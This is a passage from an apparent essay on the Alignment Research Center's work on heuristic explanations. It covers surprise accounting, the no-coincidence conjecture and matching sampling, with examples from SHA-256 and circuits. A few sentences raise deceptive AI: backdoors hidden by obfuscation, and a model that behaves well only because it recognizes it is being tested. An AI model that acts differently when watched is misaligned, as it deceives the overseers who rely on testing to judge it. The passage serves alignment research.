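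Christiano and colleagues sketch such a measure in an appendix. They start from the fact that anyone can prove that a circuit with n input bits always outputs 1 by checking all 2^n inputs. They accept this exhaustive check as an explanation, but a very bad one. Beforehand it was a mystery why 2^n outputs all happened to be 1, and afterward it is a mystery why 2^n steps of a proof all happened to work out. To reflect this, they suggest scoring an argument π for a phenomenon φ by

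log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|

Here Ẽ(φ, π) is the probability that a heuristic estimator assigns to the phenomenon φ given the argument π, and |π| is the argument's length. With both terms in bits, the best possible score is 0, and each bit of remaining surprise or length lowers it by 1. Statisticians rate hypotheses similarly, by adding the log of a hypothesis's prior probability to the log of the probability it assigns to the data. Christiano and colleagues don't defend the exact formula, because length is only a rough guide to how surprising an argument is.

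ARC later developed the idea into surprise accounting, which replaces the argument's length with its improbability and counts surprise as a cost:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The explanation's surprise measures how much of it depends on coincidence, or how many free choices someone had to make for it to fit.

ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The top and bottom halves each combine the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs 1 for all 256 combinations of input values.

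| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR of two unrelated, unbiased bits is 1 75 percent of the time, so noticing the final OR leaves 256 × log2(4/3) bits of surprise. Specifying that gate takes 1 bit because it could have been an AND. The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of gate inputs, takes 15 bits to specify, and raises the estimate only to about 78 percent. The pattern of ANDs and ORs covers 7 pairs of gates and takes 7 bits. Together, the patterns imply that the bottom half computes the exact opposite of the top half, and the OR of a bit and its opposite is always 1.

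ARC suggests judging whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the phenomenon. Suppose someone tries a million versions of a hash function with different constants, runs each on all 16-bit inputs, and keeps the one whose leftmost bit is furthest from balanced. If the versions behave like random functions, the winner will miss one half by about 4.9 standard deviations, or nearly a percentage point. A random function has a one in a million chance of deviating that much, which is 20 bits of surprise. Picking one version out of a million is also 20 bits of selection. The selection accounts for the whole bias, so there is no reason to look for a flaw in the design.

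### Scoring a hash bit and RC4's biased byte

Suppose a hash bit is 1 for a fraction 1/2 + δ of inputs. Always predicting one half leaves 1 bit of surprise per message, while knowing the true fraction would leave slightly less on average. The difference is about 2.9 × δ² bits per message, and only this excess needs an explanation. If δ is 2^-129, as for a typical random function, the excess totals about 0.7 bits over all 2^256 256-bit messages. Mean propagation gives one half without any free choices, so the explanation itself adds no surprise.

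A bias of 2^-60, by contrast, would leave about 2.5 × 10^41 bits of surprise over all 2^256 messages. Any overlooked relation that accounted for the bias would take far fewer bits to describe than it saved. But nobody can hash that many messages, and after 2^60 of them the same bias leaves an excess of only about 2.9 × 2^-60 bits. The low score for SHA-256 so far is therefore compatible with either size of bias.

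RC4's second keystream byte did leave something to explain. The presumption of independence gives it a probability of q = 1/256 of being 0, and the corrected figure is p = 511/65,536. The average excess surprise per keystream is

p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The first term is 0.00778 and the second is −0.00560, so the excess is about 0.0022 bits per keystream. That adds up to less than 6 bits for 2,560 keystreams, but about 2,200 bits for a million. The argument about a 0 at position 2 of RC4's list removes almost all of this excess. Nobody has measured how many bits the argument itself adds, but if it added 30, it would remove more bits than it added after about 14,000 keystreams.

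### A regularity whose reason is hidden

Suppose someone runs a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and gets a 1 every time. Under a default estimate of one half, those outputs have probability 2^-1000, which is 1,000 bits of surprise. The statement "this circuit always outputs 1" takes far fewer bits to write, but it only restates the regularity, while a deductive explanation has to derive it from the circuit. ARC believes that a short explanation exists whenever a circuit always returns 1, but insists that a structural estimator must not output 1 until it is given that explanation.

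But perhaps nobody can find it. Christiano and colleagues outline an argument that uses an indistinguishability obfuscator, the tool behind the undetectable backdoors described earlier. The argument starts with a circuit C that always outputs 1 and a function g that is easy to compute but hard to invert. For simplicity, we assume that exactly one string, the hidden string, makes g return all zeros. A second circuit, C′, puts a 0 in front of its input z and applies g. If the result is all zeros, C′ outputs 0. Otherwise it gives the same output as C.

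If the first bit of the hidden string is 1, no input triggers the exception in C′, so C′ always outputs 1, and nobody can efficiently tell an obfuscated copy of C′ from an obfuscated copy of C. If the bit is 0, C′ outputs 0 on exactly one input. But nobody can efficiently work out the bit, even given C′. So nobody can efficiently tell an obfuscated C from an obfuscated circuit that has one exception.

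An efficient method for finding proofs would contradict this, because it would distinguish the two circuits. It would prove that the obfuscated C always outputs 1, but would never prove the same of the circuit with an exception, since that would be false.

Whoever obfuscated the circuit can still explain the regularity by revealing the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices. Anyone can then rerun the obfuscator to confirm that these produce the obfuscated circuit. If the original circuit and the random choices together take a million bits to write down, then by the 2022 formula this explanation is far worse than none for 1,000 samples and becomes better than none only after a million. It is an excellent explanation for the claim that the circuit outputs 1 on all 2^256 of its inputs.

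The 1,000 bits are thus a good sign that an explanation is missing, but not that anyone will find it.

### Which facts need a reason

The leftmost bit of the SHA-256 digest of "abc" is 1, and the estimate of one half leaves 1 bit of surprise about that fact. A trace of the calculation would be far longer than the 1 bit it could remove. The sixty-four rounds produce 128 new state words and the expansion of the message produces another 48, so writing out these words alone takes 5,632 bits. By the 2022 formula, the fact scores −1 with no argument and less than −5,600 with the trace. Even if we didn't count steps that follow mechanically from the specification, the trace would still end in a 1 for no apparent reason, which would leave the same 1 bit of surprise.

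Longer facts can be just as ordinary. The whole digest of "abc" has 256 bits of surprise, but it also takes 256 bits to specify, and any other digest would have been equally surprising. Christiano and colleagues generalize this comparison. There are at most 2^k statements that are k bits long. If a well-calibrated estimator gives some of them probabilities below 2^-k, we should expect at most about one of those to be true. A true statement whose surprise is no larger than its length therefore needs no special reason to be true.

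Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, makes the same point with smaller numbers. There are about 1,000 statements that are 10 bits long. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten should be true, and ARC does not claim that each of the ten has a reason. A reason is needed when many more than ten are true.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason, which he calls the no-coincidence principle. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman states a restricted version that someone could in principle prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, in which each possible output comes from exactly one input. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an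 output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that

- for every reversible circuit C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept; and
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

One simple circuit with property P flips only the last bit of its input, so every input that ends in zeros produces an output that ends in 1. The advice could be the fact that the last bit always flips, which V could check by looking at the gates.

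The case n = 20 shows how surprising P is for a circuit without such a pattern. Of the 2^60 possible inputs, 2^40 end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, about one in 2^20 of these, or about a million in all, would produce an output ending in 20 zeros. The chance that none does is about e^-1,048,576, which is 1.5 million bits of surprise. But 300,000 bits are enough to describe any circuit of 10,000 gates that each act on three of the 60 bits, so there are at most about 2^300,000 such circuits, and the expected number that have property P by chance is around 2^-1,200,000. The gap widens quickly, because adding 1 to n doubles the surprise, while the description of a polynomial-size circuit grows far more slowly.

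A balanced hash bit has no such gap, because the default estimate is one half and the remaining deviation typically carries less than a bit of surprise. An ordinary hash bit therefore doesn't need the kind of reason that P needs under the same principle, and it would be unreasonable to reject the estimate of one half because no deeper fact explains it.

Both of the verifier's conditions are necessary. Without the second, V could accept every circuit. If the second covered every circuit that lacks P, V would be checking real proofs of P, and the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt. The 1 percent allowance lets V accept arguments that fall short of proof, as long as they rarely succeed for ordinary circuits.

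ARC's conjecture also relies on the kind of presumption it is meant to support. The figure of 1.5 million bits comes from treating a reversible circuit as a random permutation. Hilton considers it very likely that almost all random reversible circuits lack P, because he regards this as a very weak consequence of the conjecture that such circuits are pseudorandom permutations. If that claim about P proved false, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and he thinks ARC would have to abandon its own conjecture.

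*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* has since shown how to reduce the verifier's error below any fixed level, under a further assumption, Reduction-Regularity. Each round of the construction multiplies the share of circuits that V wrongly accepts by at most 1 − δ, for some fixed δ. If δ were one half, fourteen rounds would bring an error of 1 percent below one in a million. A stronger form of the assumption might make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP again. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so if the error shrank fast enough, V would never make a mistake.

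The conjecture is hard to refute by example, because anyone who exhibits a circuit that has property P for no reason must know that it has P, and whatever convinced them might serve as the advice. Neyman points out that this obstacle applies only to constructive refutations, since one could perhaps show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying any such circuit. He also reports that when ARC experimented with one way of generating small reversible circuits with property P, the reason they had P was obvious at a glance. The personal notes *refuting NCP* try to refute other formulations of the principle, but mark those attempts as ones that "don't count". According to the notes, the principle should hold for many compressible systems for uninteresting reasons, but not in general.

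Obfuscation does not provide an easy counterexample. If someone obfuscates a circuit that has property P for a simple reason, the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices can still serve as advice. The conjecture requires only that suitable advice exists, even if it is hard to find.

Hadamard matrices are a harder case for the broader principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nearly all mathematicians expect that one exists for every size divisible by 4, but researchers at ARC looked for a simple heuristic argument for this and did not find one. Anyone who accepts the principle must believe either that the expectation is wrong or that there is such an argument and nobody has found it.

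### When the facts come from data

ARC wants to explain neural networks, which learn from data, so it has to decide which regularities to explain. For example, a language model given "Barack" predicts "Obama". Anyone explaining the network has to accept this regularity as a brute fact about the training text, because nothing inside the network makes that name correct.

If some facts need no explanation, someone has to decide which ones. Suppose a model behaves well whenever testers ask it to. It might do so only because it recognizes a test. An explanation that accepted the good behavior as another brute fact would look complete but leave out why the model behaves well, which is what ARC most wants to know.

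Explaining as much as possible doesn't solve the problem either. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned any theory that connects them. Deriving both from gravity would lower the total surprise, so a search for good explanations would favor rediscovering Newton's physics. The search could use far more computing time than the model's training did and still never reach the parts of the network that might produce deception. A model's success can also depend on things outside it, such as a search engine or a program that runs the code it writes, and its parameters contain only partial information about these.

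ARC has changed its answer to this objection. In 2025 it expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts that have no explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth about nine pawns. By 2026 it held that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation, and that brute facts enter only with data from an unknown source. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess and the programs playing, so a good explanation should predict how much losing the queen hurts a program's chances against a given opponent, and do so more accurately than playing out a batch of games.

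ARC relies on simplicity to separate facts about the data from facts about the model. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts about the world would not include it among them. The ARC researcher whose overview appeared earlier adds that training has heavily optimized a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized the facts of nature in that way. He therefore considers it safe to learn about the data from samples, as long as the understanding of the model comes from its structure.

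ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviors deserve an explanation. It hopes to find a single explanation, about as large as the model, that captures the model's structure and helps answer any typical question about it. ARC would then not have to divide limited effort among behaviors, but the goal is much more ambitious, and ARC has not yet tested its way of separating data from computation.

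SHA-256 is a purely computational system, so the objection hardly applies when the messages are uniformly random, but it can arise for hashes in ordinary use. Suppose that half the entries in a download log are for one popular file whose digest begins with a 1. The leftmost bit will then be 1 in about three quarters of the entries because people like the file, and no analysis of SHA-256 would reveal that cause.

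### Matching the accuracy of sampling

Since 2025, ARC has mostly judged its explanations by a more practical measure, which is whether they allow an estimator to do as well as random sampling in the same computing time. It calls the claim that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. The principle concerns a function M with parameters θ, which takes a context c and a random input x. For every such family of functions, there should be an estimator, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator takes about as long as running the function 1/ε² times, and satisfies

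average over c of (estimate − true average over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x

The right side is the expected squared error from 1/ε² random samples. A balanced bit has variance 1/4, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of half a percentage point, and the estimator has to do at least as well.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, which for ARC roughly means deductive in the sense described in the first section. The contexts prevent cheating, because without them π could simply contain the answer. For SHA-256, c could be the first 128 bits of a message and x the remaining 128. No short explanation could list the share of 1s for all 2^128 contexts.

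ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit on 100 bits for which mean propagation gives 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. One possible cause is that several gates reuse the same inputs, which π can describe, as in the three-input circuit from the section on SHA-256. It could also be that only the first 10 input bits affect the output, and by chance 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Nothing further explains that percentage, so π only lists the bits that matter, and the estimator runs all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it counts each of the rest as one half and still does slightly better than sampling.

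If SHA-256 resembles a random function, an estimate of one half easily meets the standard. With the first 128 bits fixed, the share of 1s among the 2^128 possible completions typically differs from one half by about 2^-65. An estimate from 2^60 samples typically misses the true share by about 2^-31, so always answering one half is more accurate than any sample anyone could collect. If the bit turned out to have a bias of one in 100,000, a large sample would be more accurate, and the principle would imply that the bias has a structural explanation.

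This version of the principle covers every θ, including obfuscated circuits, but for those it implies only that an explanation exists. ARC's second version, "train and explain", also requires an algorithm to find the explanation. This algorithm is given all the random choices of the process that produced θ and may run for about as long as that process did. If the process wrote a simple circuit and then obfuscated it, the algorithm can record the simple circuit. It can also report that θ is the most biased of a million candidates, even though the estimator can't verify this.

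In 2026 ARC's work centers on an average-case version, in which the estimator has to match sampling only on average over random members of a family. Its simplest form involves no advice. This is a much weaker requirement for cryptographic circuits. Suppose that one random circuit in 2^100 hides a structure that makes the estimate wrong by one half, and that the estimator is nearly exact on all the others. These rare circuits add only 2^-102 to the average squared error. For balanced outputs, sampling needs more than 2^100 samples to achieve a lower error. A worst-case version would also require a good estimate for each of the rare circuits, including any that someone had built to defeat analysis.

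The average-case version still becomes demanding as the permitted running time grows, because rarer and rarer circuits begin to matter. For random programs with a limit on their running time, ARC notes that the estimator would eventually have to converge to the right answer for every program. Without an explanation, it would probably have to search for structure itself. ARC reports having solved much simpler cases, including random multilayer perceptrons, the share of a sphere that lies within many random half-spaces, and the chance that random inputs satisfy a random logical formula of a standard type.

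None of these results covers SHA-256, which is far from a typical random circuit. It applies the same round sixty-four times, so its description is much shorter than a list of its gates. ARC expects this kind of repetition to be hard to handle. It has no estimator for random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, and it thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them than in networks with fresh weights in each layer.

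ARC's current idea is to describe each special case as a typical member of some narrower family. For SHA-256, the natural family would be all versions with different round constants. If someone found an estimator for that family and it returned one half, we would know that most versions are nearly balanced, but the standard constants could still be an exception.
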